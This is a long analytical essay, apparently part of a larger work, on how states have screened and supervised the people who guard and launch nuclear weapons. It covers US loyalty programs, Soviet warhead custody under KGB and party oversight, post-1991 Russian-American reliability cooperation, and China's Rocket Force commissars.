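### Unauthorized acts and unlawful orders

Bruce Blair, a former missile crewman who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, told Rosenbaum that he had worked out how to launch a large number of missiles without authorization. Better locks and procedures can fix the weakness Blair found, but they don't resolve Hering's question. An authentication code confirms that an order came from the right office, but not that the person in that office is sane or acting within the law.

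Coded locks, the two-person rule and reliability screening all make it harder for people to use a weapon without orders. None of them stops a crew from obeying an unlawful order that arrives through the proper channel, and screening out people with doubts can make obedience more likely.

Suppose four officers must all act to launch a missile, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing an unlawful order. All four would obey about 66% of the time. If the service removes doubters until each officer's chance of refusing is 1%, all four would obey about 96% of the time. In practice, other crews could step in for those who refused, so a few refusals would offer less protection than these figures suggest.

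Keeping the doubters is a useful safeguard only if they know enough to refuse the right orders, and missile crews know very little. If doubters can't tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, the same 10% chance of refusal would also block about a third of lawful orders.

A check on unlawful orders therefore belongs higher up, with people who can see the target and the reasons for the attack. In 2018 the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman proposed such a check for cases where the United States would use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would have to certify that the president's order was genuine, and the attorney general that it was legal. But presidents choose both officials, so the value of this check would depend on whether the president had chosen them for competence and integrity or for personal loyalty.

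### Why a ruler might prefer a less able minister

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin proposed an explanation for this choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, theirs was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

In the model, a dictator hires a minister, or vizier, whom a plotter may later ask for help in overthrowing him. Some plotters are strong enough to win with the minister's help, while others would fail even with it. A competent minister is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones, which makes him both useful and dangerous to the dictator. Nobody in the model has convictions, so a minister betrays the dictator if he expects to gain by it.

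Suppose, for example, that 30% of plotters are strong, and that a minister gains 10 by joining a strong one and loses 10 by joining a weak one. If he can't tell them apart, joining loses him 4 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4), so he always stays loyal, but if he can, he joins every strong plotter and turns down the rest.

Now suppose the competent minister's work is worth 1 to the dictator, losing power would cost the dictator 20, and a plotter approaches the minister with probability *q*. Hiring the competent minister makes sense only if:

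$$1 > q \times 0.3 \times 20, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

A dictator therefore hires an able minister when he is secure and a mediocre one when he is threatened. Promises and threats only partly secure the minister's loyalty, because the minister has to trust the dictator to deliver a promised reward, and a dictator who has lost power can't punish anyone.

*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), an article by one of the model's creators, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is a poor tool for precise forecasts. The article says the model illustrates recent events well, but those events don't test it, since most governments have a few incompetent ministers.

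The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge gives more systematic evidence in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She argues that Saddam Hussein's measures against coups, including promoting officers for political loyalty and limiting training, hurt Iraq's army early in its war with Iran. Its performance improved after he relaxed some of these practices under pressure from the war. This fits the broad idea that rulers who fear coups make their armies less competent, though the damage came from many practices besides how people were chosen.

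Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel, in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), found that Argentine officers with poor records were more likely to join the secret police under the dictatorship of the 1970s and 1980s. They argue that these officers took on unpleasant work for the regime to rescue their stalled careers. Such people may be loyal because they have no other way to advance, whereas Egorov and Sonin attribute loyalty to being bad at judging plots.

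A ruler with enough trusted candidates, however, may not have to sacrifice much competence for loyalty. *Political Selection in China* (Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, 2015) found that strong economic growth raised a provincial leader's chance of promotion more if the leader had personal ties to top officials. The party's leaders seem to have rewarded competence most in people they already trusted.

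The model also fits ministers better than technicians. A minister's political judgment helps him both do his job and pick the right moment for treason. Skill at maintaining a warhead doesn't help a technician predict whether a coup will succeed, so a ruler gains less by choosing a less competent one. But a technician may still be dangerous if his work gives him something he could use to seize power himself. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the minister can only help somebody else take power. Gehlbach and two colleagues have been working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to replace him.

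### The federal loyalty programs of 1947 and 1953

Democratic governments have also screened large numbers of employees for loyalty. In March 1947 President Harry Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone in the civilian executive branch. Agencies could dismiss anyone they had reasonable grounds to believe was disloyal to the government. The evidence could include membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, any group on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations. Employees could ask for a hearing but had no guarantee of learning who had accused them. In 1951 Truman made dismissal easier by requiring only reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty.

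Seth Richardson, who chaired the program's review board, told senators in 1950 that investigators had checked about three million people and found no cases of espionage. Defectors and decoded Soviet messages did expose several spies who had worked in the government in the 1930s and 1940s. But many of them had left by 1947, and a question about political clubs was unlikely to catch a careful agent who had been told to avoid such clubs.

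President Dwight Eisenhower replaced the program in April 1953 with a broader one. Agencies now had to find that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". His order listed sabotage, espionage and subversive associations alongside heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental illness and "sexual perversion". Agencies used the last of these as grounds to dismiss gay employees. The order therefore combined screening for loyalty and reliability in a single judgment.

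An agency could dismiss a heavy drinker as a "security risk" without calling him disloyal, which was an advantage for some employees. But the public tended to take "security risk" to mean "Communist". Politicians who supported the administration encouraged the confusion by citing the total number of security dismissals as evidence that it was driving subversives out of government.

The new standard also covered jobs with no connection to secrets. The government dismissed Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, over his alleged association with a group on the attorney general's list. In 1956 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor, because the law behind the program allowed such dismissals only from jobs that affected national security.

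### Polygraphs and political questions in 2025

In January 2025 the Associated Press reported that aides to the incoming Trump administration had questioned career staff at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. They asked whom the staff had voted for, which politicians they had given money to and what they had posted online. Michael Waltz, the incoming national security adviser, had said publicly that he wanted people fully aligned with the president's agenda.

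A president can reasonably expect advisers to share his aims, since they help make policy. He has much less reason to expect this of someone who guards or repairs a weapon, because that job should be the same whoever wins the election. Even for advisers, asking how they voted reveals little about whether they would give honest advice or carry out a decision they disliked.

Polygraphs raised a similar problem at the FBI. The bureau said in the spring of 2025 that it was using them to find the source of serious leaks. In July The New York Times reported that examiners had also asked some senior employees whether they had said anything negative about Kash Patel, the bureau's director. The FBI declined to discuss this, citing personnel matters.

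Screeners who ask an employee about leaks are checking whether the employee follows the rules, but if they ask about criticism of the director, they are checking loyalty to one officeholder. An employee who has never leaked anything could fail the second question.

The polygraph may also be better at finding critics than spies, because critics are much more common. With the low threshold for failing in the National Research Council's example, only about 0.5% of those who failed were spies. If 30% of employees have criticized the director and the test works equally well on that question, about 68% of those who fail are critics.

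## Soviet custody of warheads under military, KGB and party supervision

For much of the Cold War, the Soviet officers who stored nuclear warheads and the officers who would have fired them belonged to different organizations. Commanders of battlefield missiles had no warheads in peacetime, when these were held by officers with no means of launching them. The KGB (the state security service) and the Communist Party watched both groups. This system made it hard for any one officer to do much alone, whereas the American program relies heavily on one commander's judgment of each person.

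### Who held the warheads

Lavrenty Beria oversaw both the security police and the early bomb program, in which the police were deeply involved. After his fall in 1953, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, purges of police officers reduced the police presence in the nuclear complex, and the program became an industrial ministry, uninformatively named Medium Machine Building.

The agencies that built the first Soviet warheads also controlled their storage. Vladimir Verkhovtsev (2011) describes how the stores passed to the military in *Обеспечение безопасности ядерного оружия* ("Ensuring the Security of Nuclear Weapons"). Verkhovtsev was a general who had headed the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Defense Ministry that looks after warheads. He dates the directorate's origin to September 4, 1947, when the General Staff set up a special department for nuclear matters. Two years later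 this department became the ministry's Sixth Directorate, which oversaw military work on developing and testing the weapons. The storage units stayed under the civilian agency in charge of the bomb program, and then under the weapons ministry, until the Defense Ministry took them over in 1958.

Even this account gives two dates for the transfer, "by the beginning of 1958" and August of that year. Perhaps the formal decision came first and the bases changed hands over the following months. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007) puts the founding of the directorate two days later, on September 6, 1947, a minor difference. The Federation of American Scientists' *12th Main Directorate* disagrees more substantially. It describes a merger of the civilian and military bodies soon after the first Soviet test in 1949, which would put the stockpile under central military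 direction almost a decade earlier. Verkhovtsev's version is more detailed, since he names the successive owners of the storage units.

Historians also disagree about whether the KGB held the warheads. FAS's *Special Departments in the Armed Forces*, which describes the situation in 1989, cites Western sources who believed that the KGB held and transported them until the late 1960s. A CIA (1963) report relayed an informant's claim that the army's Chief Artillery Directorate was responsible for storage and transport, and that a general there coordinated site security with the KGB.

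Soviet documents from the Cuban missile crisis are evidence against long KGB custody of warheads. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, cites a memorandum of September 8, 1962, about sending warheads to Cuba, which the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff addressed to the head of the 12th Main Directorate. A military officer, Colonel Nikolai Beloborodov, was in charge of the warheads on the island. The KGB may well have helped protect the storage sites without controlling the warheads, and foreigners could easily have confused the two roles because the directorate was practically invisible to the public in Soviet times.

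### From the storage site to the missile

The directorate's storage units were known as "formations S", and other soldiers called them the "mute" troops. They took no orders from the regional military command. In 1964 the chief of staff of the Kiev Military District reported that his headquarters did not know the units' real names or locations, according to Saichuk's *Soviet nuclear support troops (“mute” troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*. The paper draws on declassified orders and officers' memoirs.

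The table follows a warhead for a battlefield missile. It combines Saichuk's account of the 1970s and 1980s, Beloborodov's description of the rules in Cuba, and Verkhovtsev's description of how crews handle warheads, so the details may not all have applied at the same time.

| Step | Who had to act |
|---|---|
| Authorizing release | Chief of the General Staff, by written order in peacetime |
| Taking the warhead out of storage | Custodians, after receiving their own codes |
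| Working on the warhead | A team of at least three custodians, including one who checks each operation |
| Driving it to a meeting point | The custodians' convoy, with its own guards |
| Handing it over | Custodians and the missile unit, on a radio signal |
| Fitting it to the missile | A crew of custodians |
| Launching | The missile crew, on orders through its own chain of command |

The first step was tested in late 1975, when the chief of the General Staff, Viktor Kulikov, visited a missile regiment and gave the warhead base an oral order to deliver four warheads. The base commander refused, came to the command post and asked to speak to Kulikov alone because the subject was top secret. Kulikov then admitted that the base commander was right.

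The base commander only had to check whether there was a piece of paper, a much easier question than Harold Hering's. A rule like this lets a junior officer refuse a very senior one, but like an authentication code, it can't stop a bad order that arrives in the proper form.

The Soviet Union relied on its command system, rather than separate storage, to control long-range missiles that stood on alert with their warheads attached. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* explains that the supreme commander could normally transmit a launch order only after the early-warning system had reported an attack. For a first strike, staff at the central command post would have had to generate the attack signal by hand, on orders from both the supreme commander and the defense minister. This requirement was meant to stop the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone. Very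 little reliable information about the system is public.

### What separate custody prevented

Issa Pliev, the trusted general who commanded Soviet forces in Cuba, was a close friend of both the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky. In September 1962, Malinovsky considered letting Pliev use short-range nuclear missiles against an American invasion if Pliev lost contact with Moscow. Malinovsky's staff drafted the order, but he did not sign it. On October 22 and 25, he sent telegrams forbidding any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's approval.

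On October 26 Pliev apparently asked for permission to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare the short-range missiles for launch. Moscow refused both requests. A Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, claimed in 1994 that Pliev had already ordered some warheads out of storage, but he later told Kramer that he could not be certain. Beloborodov insisted that no warhead had left storage and that none could have left without his knowledge. Pliev's deputy supported Beloborodov's account.

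The episode shows that a general determined to act alone would have needed help. The weapons in Cuba had no coded locks, but the missile officers needed an order from the General Staff through their own chain, and Beloborodov needed separate codes. Because Pliev asked first, the episode doesn't show whether separate custody would have stopped such a general. The last warheads stayed in Cuba until December, according to the National Security Archive (2013), so these procedures had to keep working for weeks after the crisis peaked.

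The same separation let Moscow give its allies missiles without giving them a nuclear force. East European armies had launchers that could fire nuclear warheads, but Soviet troops kept the warheads in bunkers that local officers could not enter. Romania, Czechoslovakia and Hungary pressed for a say in nuclear decisions in the mid-1960s, without success. A government that changed sides would have kept its launchers but had no warheads for them unless it seized a bunker.

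Kramer writes that Soviet leaders considered separation a "sufficient (if cumbersome)" barrier before the Cuban crisis. Afterwards they seem to have decided it was not enough, and they added electronic locks to strategic missiles from the late 1960s and to shorter-range weapons by the early to mid-1970s. Kramer calls his conclusions tentative because the most important records were still closed in Moscow.

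### What it cost

Keeping warheads separate from the missile units made them slower to use. Planners in the Odessa Military District expected to need up to 600 nuclear weapons for their first wartime operation, far more than the district stored in peacetime. Custodians would have had to bring the rest by rail from central depots, transfer them to trucks and find the missile units, possibly under attack.

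Exercises showed that handing warheads over to missile units could easily go wrong. In February 1979 a convoy of custodians and the vehicles of a missile brigade agreed to meet at an inconspicuous spot, got lost, and took a long time to find each other. Both also missed the radio signal to begin the handover. After that, planners chose obvious meeting places such as crossroads. In 1981 the head of the 12th Main Directorate led a larger exercise, Uranium-6, and concluded that the service could do its job overall. But a mobile base that might have to send out 11 convoys had only four radios for communicating with them.

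Secrecy also caused mistakes. Bulgarian troops practiced for years with helicopters that could not carry a real warhead, because the Soviet side would not tell them how big or heavy one was, and they discovered the problem almost by accident. The commander of the Carpathian Military District once ordered anti-aircraft missiles into a nuclear store because it was secret and had room, but the General Staff overruled him.

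The custodians could also use secrecy to protect themselves. In February 1982 soldiers in the Carpathian district were demonstrating a vehicle for carrying warheads, in which officers had been keeping cans of gasoline. The fumes ignited, and the fire destroyed the special compartment. The unit hid the loss and hoped to repair the vehicle quietly before its retirement date. Its superiors learned of the fire only in 1986. Saichuk mentions no warhead in the vehicle, so the fire does not disprove Verkhovtsev's claim that Soviet and Russian nuclear munitions have never had an accident. But the claim deserves some doubt, because the unit was able to hide the fire for four years.

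### Three supervisors

A Soviet officer answered first to his commander, who gave him orders and judged his work. Someone from the KGB and someone from the party also watched him, and neither one's career depended on that commander.

One supervisor was the KGB officer in the unit's special department. FAS explains that these departments officially did counterintelligence but also watched for political dissent. They controlled security clearances, could see personnel files, listened to telephone calls, read mail and recruited informers among the soldiers. Under American peer reporting, everyone is expected to report openly on everyone else, whereas a Soviet officer did not know which of his colleagues was reporting on him. Fear of informers might have deterred some misconduct, but it also gave people a reason not to confide in a colleague about drinking or depression.

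The political officer was the commander's deputy for political affairs. He ran political lessons and party meetings, looked after morale and discipline, and wrote assessments that could help or ruin a career. His own chain of superiors led up to the Main Political Directorate, which had the standing of a department of the party's Central Committee. In the early Soviet decades, political commissars at times shared command and could block orders. From 1942 the commander was formally in sole charge, but his deputy could still complain about him to the party.

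Both the party and the KGB helped supervise nuclear storage. In one army, Saichuk writes, only a few senior people could enter the warhead area, including the head of the political department. The head of the special department, the KGB's arm in the military, had to approve other visitors. Around the larger depots, supervision extended to family life. One depot near Kiev had a closed town of 3,200 people with its own school, shops and KGB office, so residents had few places away from the base where they could avoid notice.

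A 1976 dispute in Belorussia tested this arrangement. Lieutenant General G. G. Armenopolov, commander of the 28th Army, arrived at its mobile warhead base with several people the special department had not approved. He found that 90% of the vehicles that carried and loaded missiles had flat tires and some had no batteries. He declared a combat alert and ordered six warheads delivered to his missile brigade within four hours. The head of the special department accused him of abusing his authority and threatened to report him. Armenopolov posted his signals chief at the communications console to stop anyone from calling the district command or Moscow.

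No vehicle could leave in 14 hours. The army's military council decided to dismiss the commander of the base, although he had protectors in Moscow. Armenopolov was right about the vehicles, but a general had ordered warheads out of storage on his own initiative and cut off the man who was supposed to report him. Flat tires seem to have kept the warheads in place. Saichuk mentions no refusal by the custodians like the one Kulikov had met months earlier. The KGB's reporting line was formally independent, but its officer here depended on the commander's telephones.

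### How the Soviet Union chose its nuclear personnel

In 1991, Abrams had no access to written Soviet guidelines comparable to the American manual. He reported that the authorities reviewed recruits' dossiers before assigning them to training, and sent only intelligent recruits with "sound" political backgrounds to demanding branches such as the strategic rocket forces. Such dossiers held plenty of information about a recruit's family, party record and associates, but were little help in predicting how he would behave under sustained strain.

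He also wrote that the authorities selected nuclear personnel by ethnicity. Russians made up barely half of the Soviet population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. His evidence is thin: a private communication from one academic and a newspaper remark by another. The officer corps was heavily Slavic, so some of the imbalance could have arisen without a special rule for nuclear posts. If there was such a rule, it treated ancestry as a sign of loyalty, which would have excluded many dependable people without screening out unreliable Russians.

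The evidence for medical and psychological screening is weaker still. Abrams thought something like the American program was "probably" in place, and noted that Soviet specialists wrote about stress and the value of psychological tests. Verkhovtsev says the 12th Main Directorate had an orderly system for selecting and training its engineers by the mid-1960s, but he doesn't say what health standards it used. He mentions drug tests and polygraphs only when describing practice in 2011.

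Heavy drinking would have been the obvious problem to screen for. According to Abrams, officers and sergeants may have accounted for more than three-quarters of the alcoholics and heavy drinkers in the Soviet forces. The military put known drinkers under observation and treatment and could discharge them. There are no published figures on how many people it removed from nuclear work, for drinking or any other reason.

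### The *Storozhevoy* mutiny

On the night of November 8, 1975, the political officer of the Soviet frigate *Storozhevoy* took over his ship in the port of Riga. The takeover tested the idea that a party supervisor keeps a crew loyal, though it was not a case of nuclear custody.

Valery Sablin lured the captain, Anatoly Potulny, below deck and locked him in. He told the officers and warrant officers that he meant to sail to Leningrad and broadcast an appeal for a new revolution against a corrupt leadership. About half went along with him, and he had the others confined. He also won over the sailors after showing them *Battleship Potemkin*, Sergei Eisenstein's film about a 1905 mutiny.

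One officer slipped off the ship and raised the alarm, but the people he told were slow to believe him. The *Storozhevoy* headed out of the Gulf of Riga, and Soviet leaders feared it was defecting to Sweden. Soviet aircraft bombed it and damaged its steering. By then some of the crew had freed Potulny, who shot Sablin in the leg and took back command. A court convicted Sablin of treason, and he was executed in August 1976.

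Valery Sablin, who led the 1975 mutiny on the Soviet warship Storozhevoy, had looked like an excellent choice for political officer. He was a Russian from a naval family, a party member and a graduate of the military's political academy. His record contained one warning, a reprimand for a critical letter he had sent to Khrushchev as a young officer, but his superiors promoted him anyway. He also seems to have sincerely believed in Lenin's revolution and thought that the men in power had betrayed it. A careerist who merely recited the party line would never have risked his life in a mutiny, so a party that looks for true believers may also pick people who will hold its leaders to their own doctrine.

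Sablin's post made the mutiny easier. His job was to talk to sailors about politics, so he could learn their grievances and address them without arousing suspicion. Many of the sailors were also used to hearing the party's views from him. He had confided in at least one sailor beforehand, but no informer's warning stopped him in time.

Adding a supervisor can therefore add a risk as well as a check. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would lead a mutiny if he could. If only the captain has enough authority to try, the chance that a ship has such an officer in a position to act is 0.1%. If the political officer has enough authority too, the chance is about 0.2%, and his presence makes the ship safer only if he prevents more mutinies than he might start. The warhead custodians added less risk of this kind, because a rebellious custodian on land would still have had no missile. That protection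 would have been much weaker on a ship that had already loaded nuclear weapons and sailed, since the weapons and the means of firing them were both on board.

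## Russian custodians after 1991 and the American-funded reliability programs

The Soviet system of three supervisors broke down within months in 1991. The party's political officers lost their place in the armed forces after the failed coup that August, and by the end of the year the government had broken up the KGB and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The 12th Main Directorate passed to the Russian Defense Ministry. It still had thousands of warheads but much less money for the people who looked after them.

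Careful selection isn't enough. A custodian who was sound when hired also needs a living wage, housing for his family, social standing, and superiors who would notice if something went wrong. If he loses these, he may start drinking or consider a bribe from an outsider, even if he did well in his entry interview ten years earlier.

### Pay, housing and supervision in the 1990s

The Russian television program *Top Secret* reported in 2001 that the directorate's situation had become "catastrophic" in the mid-1990s, with officers at its sites earning no more than $70 a month. That figure comes from the broadcast, not from payroll records. At that wage, a bribe of $8,400 would have equaled ten years' pay. William Moon, who managed the American side of the work on warhead security, cites the program in *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* and recalls that American officials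 feared unpaid custodians would be open to bribes. The directorate took the American concern seriously. It replied that it already monitored all its people closely, but acknowledged that conditions might justify some help.

The directorate usually kept people at one remote base for most of their careers. Their homes came with their jobs, and many stayed in the same community after they retired. Moon thinks neighbors who knew each other this well would quickly have noticed odd behavior or a stranger. But under this arrangement, an officer whose wages stopped could not easily move away to earn a living, and one who admitted a problem might put his family's home at risk.

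From the 1997 budget onward, Congress barred the American aid program from paying for Russian military housing or job retraining, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005). The program could therefore pay for equipment to detect drinking among custodians, but not for better housing for them.

Senior people were also struggling. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff. Even basic services were unreliable. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Pentagon's official history of the aid program, cites a report that the national electricity company cut off power to missile force facilities in the Ivanovo region in September 2000.

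### Shootings and rumors of missing warheads

The worst known incidents came in September 1998, a few weeks after the ruble collapsed. Soldiers at the nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya killed a guard and took hostages while trying to seize an aircraft. Alexander Kuzminykh, a 19-year-old sailor, killed eight people on a nuclear-powered submarine near Murmansk, barricaded himself in the torpedo room and died there. At Mayak, which stored tons of plutonium, a sergeant shot and killed two fellow guards and fled with his rifle.

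None of these men stole a warhead, and it isn't clear that poverty drove any of them to violence. Young servicemen at the US Navy's Bangor base, who were paid on time, also killed themselves and others. The incidents are better evidence that armed men with serious problems were serving close to nuclear weapons, reactors and materials, and that their superiors had failed to stop them in time.

There is much less evidence for claims that warheads had gone missing. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a general who had briefly run Russia's Security Council, said that about 100 portable nuclear bombs were unaccounted for. Russian officials denied it, and nobody has since produced one. General Eugene Habiger, who had commanded America's strategic nuclear forces, visited several Russian storage sites in October 1997 and June 1998 and said he had no major concerns about their security, according to the Congressional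 Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*. His opinion carries some weight because he knew what a secure site looked like, but he saw only a few sites, presumably ones his hosts were willing to show him, and both visits took place before the ruble collapsed.

### What the United States supplied

Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program in 1991 to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) reports that the Defense and Energy Departments had committed $1.8 billion since 1992 to security at Russian nuclear, chemical and biological sites, about 98% of it for nuclear materials and warheads. The money bought fences, cameras, entry controls and training. GAO lists the drug and alcohol tests, laboratory equipment and polygraphs for the directorate's guards and custodians but doesn't give a separate cost for them.

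The personnel work began with a Russian request. In 1997 the directorate asked for a drug and alcohol laboratory at its new training center in Sergiev Posad, north of Moscow. The Americans agreed after specialists from both countries had compared their methods, and later paid for a second laboratory in the Russian Far East. Moon gives these totals for the whole program:

| Supplied | Number |
|---|---|
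| Cups that screen urine for five kinds of drug | 92,200 |
| Polygraphs | 33 |
| People trained in alcohol testing | 99 |
| People trained to run polygraphs | 74 |
| People trained to assess psychological stability | 116 |
| Laboratory specialists trained | 6 |

The cups would have been enough to test 10,000 people once a year for about nine years. The number of people the directorate tested is not public.

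The first laboratory lost a year of work because of a translation error. To be certified, it had to import "standards", which are carefully diluted drugs for calibrating the equipment. Interpreters hired by a contractor used the Russian word for "samples", so the Russians spent the year seeking permission to import small amounts of undiluted drugs, which export laws forbade.

Some American officials feared that Russia would use the polygraphs to hunt for spies, including American ones. The program therefore bought 15 ordinary commercial machines and later replaced them with 15 Russian ones, choosing these over a more sophisticated Russian model. The directorate, which said it wanted the machines to screen recruits, did not object.

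By 2009 the two sides trusted each other enough for the Pentagon to release its PRP directive with very little blacked out. The directorate used it to write detailed rules of its own but did not adopt the American approach to alcohol and drugs.

### Testing the person or the mission

The Russians asked their American colleagues whether they had a test for a hangover, but they did not. According to Moon, the directorate wanted to know whether someone was fit for the shift or convoy about to start, rather than to control how much its people drank. It checked them beforehand for alcohol, drugs, stress and psychological trouble. Anyone who failed missed that job but normally faced no further penalty unless a follow-up investigation found something worse. The Americans tested people at random to deter misuse and find those with a lasting problem, who could then lose their posts or face charges.

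Suppose a man gets drunk one night in ten and a test the next morning always detects it. One random test a year has a 10% chance of catching him. If he works 60 shifts a year, takes a test before each one and drinks regardless of his schedule, the tests have a 99.8% chance of catching him at least once (1 − 0.9⁶⁰). If he never drinks before a shift, the Russian tests will never catch him, but he will be sober whenever he handles a warhead.

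The Russian method is therefore good at keeping drunk people away from warheads, and its mild penalty gives them less reason to hide that they are unfit for duty. But it reveals little about problems that don't show on the day, such as debts or a slowly worsening addiction. Combining it with random tests would cover both kinds of problem, but neither country considered this.

The Americans were also skeptical when the Russians asked for a computerized stress test, which sounded like a magic measure of sanity. They understood it after watching a field exercise. The computer timed a person's answers to simple questions. Anyone unusually slow could go to a "relaxation" tent, sleep or listen to calm music, and retake the test before returning to duty.

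The directorate thought its system was stricter than the American one in some respects. Colonel General Igor Valynkin, who led it during much of this cooperation, reportedly interviewed every new candidate himself. Train crews delivering warheads to storage sites had the same clearances as the site guards, but bulletproof glass separated the two groups while they exchanged paperwork, so that they could not easily conspire.

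In January 2001 a Russian delegation tried to show that the American system had gaps. At the entrance to the nuclear storage area at Kings Bay, a US Navy base in Georgia, two of the visitors swapped identity cards, and the contractor checking the photographs let both in. When they revealed the swap, guards drew machine guns. The test showed that a checkpoint depends on how carefully the person there checks the cards, but the navy never invited the directorate back to one of its nuclear bases.

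### What the Americans could check

American auditors could confirm that the polygraphs and portable alcohol testers were at the agreed locations, and visitors to Sergiev Posad could see the drug laboratory. But they could not learn from these visits how many people had failed, or whether a commander had put them back on duty anyway. In 2003, GAO repeated the view of Pentagon officials that the Russians were using the equipment and took reliability seriously. These officials ran the program, so they had an interest in its success.

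The directorate restricted access to its storage sites even more. By early 2003 it had let the Pentagon visit only two, as demonstrations, and would not disclose how many there were. The Pentagon had not been able to install the more advanced equipment, such as entry controls that limit which staff can reach the warheads, at any of them. The Energy Department did better with the Russian Navy, possibly because it sent civilian experts. It had improved 33 of the navy's 36 sites, though it had never visited nine of them.

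The two governments found a way to check the fencing without letting Americans into the sites. Harahan describes a camera kept in a locked box some distance from each site. An American auditor would unlock the box, and a Russian officer would take the camera, photograph the new fence and bring back the pictures. A similar arrangement for personnel might have let auditors see anonymous totals of tests, failures and suspensions, but there is no sign that the two sides agreed on one.

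Without such figures, the Americans mostly counted what they had delivered, which could be misleading. The Pentagon bought 123 kilometers of fencing, but by spring 2002 the Russians reported having put up only 42, because they lacked the money to install the rest. The Pentagon also committed $45 million to a computer system originally meant to track every Russian warhead. In 2001 the Russians restricted it to warheads awaiting dismantlement, and GAO found some of the computers sitting in warehouses.

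By June 2005 the Pentagon had completed 77 projects across the whole aid program without a final evaluation of any of them, according to GAO. A White House budget review used the number of railcars bought each year as the output measure for a related program to move warheads by train. Unlike railcars, which can move warheads even if nobody changes their habits, polygraphs and drug-test cups are useful only if someone uses them and acts on the results.

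Russia had reasons other than hiding failures to limit access. A list of storage sites would have shown an attacker what to target, and the United States was just as unwilling to open its own sites. American policy also delayed the work. In 2002 the US government went eight months without signing contracts for new warhead security projects because it would not certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements.

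### After the American money stopped

The National Academies' *Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* dates the end of the personnel reliability project to August 2005, when the Pentagon delivered the last 5,000 test cups and the directorate took full responsibility. Moon says that the Americans supplied maintenance and spare parts until 2013. Both accounts can be true if the directorate took charge of the screening while the Americans kept servicing the equipment. Work continued after 2005. A joint paper by the Russian Defense Ministry and America's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Standing Up a Narcotic Confirmation Laboratory for the Russian Federation* (2010), describes drug screening of military and civilian staff and laboratory checks on positive results.

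In 2013 President Vladimir Putin let the main agreement expire. According to Moon, one of his reasons was that the Americans had not allowed enough visits in return, partly because of the trick at Kings Bay. A narrower agreement replaced it but left out the Russian Defense Ministry.

Moon writes that the directorate took on the specialists the Americans had trained and that they kept the program going after 2013. This is plausible, since the Russians had asked for much of the equipment and had fitted it into their own routine. But Moon ran the American program, and no outsider has published an audit of how the program ran after that.

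### The officer called Anton

BBC News' *Russian deserter reveals war secrets of guarding nuclear base* (2024) is the most detailed public account from inside a Russian nuclear base since the invasion of Ukraine. The BBC interviewed a former officer outside Russia and gave him the pseudonym Anton. He said his base went on full combat alert on February 24, 2022, the day of the invasion, with its weapons ready for use. According to NDTV's summary of the interview, the alert lasted two to three weeks, during which he and his colleagues had to stay on the base with only state television for news.

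According to International Business Times, Anton also said that selection was very strict, there were no conscripts, and everyone faced "constant checks and lie-detector tests". Pay was much higher than elsewhere in the army, and the troops were not sent to the war.

Documents Anton showed the BBC confirmed his rank, unit and base, so he was in a position to know what he described, but the BBC could not independently verify all of it. Putin announced a nuclear alert three days after the invasion, which fits Anton's story but does not confirm that his base had gone on alert earlier. His account of the lie-detector tests fits what General Verkhovtsev said about the directorate's practice in 2011. But it covers only one base, and Anton did not say how many people failed or what happened to them.

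If he is right about pay and conscripts, custodians now have good reasons to stay, including safety from the front, whereas in the 1990s they might have been better off leaving. But commanders can also punish them severely by sending them there. A Russian guard who admits to a drinking problem might fear being sent to fight, while an American airman who does so may lose his career.

Anton's case suggests that this fear is realistic. He said he had passed every check on his fitness to guard nuclear weapons. By his account, his superiors transferred him to an assault brigade because he refused an order to lecture his troops that Ukrainian civilians were combatants and should be killed. He waited until he had left the nuclear base to desert, because he thought the security service there would have caught him.

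## Political supervision and purges in China's Rocket Force

Unlike the Russian armed forces, which lost their party supervisors in 1991, the Chinese military still has a political officer working beside the commander of every unit. These include the units of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles and looks after its nuclear warheads. Even so, four successive commanders of the force have been purged since 2023.

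### The commander and the commissar

The Red Army, forerunner of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), assigned its first political commissars to units in 1929, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective*. In a modern unit, the commander runs training and operations, and a commissar of equal standing handles political education, morale and party affairs. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, reports that every level of China's ground force has some form of political supervision, based on the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

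Neither the commander nor the commissar can settle important matters alone. The unit's party committee decides them. Between its meetings, a standing committee of five or six members does so, and it has a say in training, supplies and personnel. The commissar is usually its secretary and the commander his deputy. This is also true at the top of the services. Yu Zhongfu, who became the air force's commissar in 2015, was also secretary of its standing committee, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute (2021), a US Air Force research center.

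A Soviet political officer after 1942 could complain about the commander but did not share command. A Chinese commissar helps make the decisions and usually leads the party committee. He has more power than the Soviet officer had to stop a bad decision, but also more reason to hide one he helped make.

### Who can block a career

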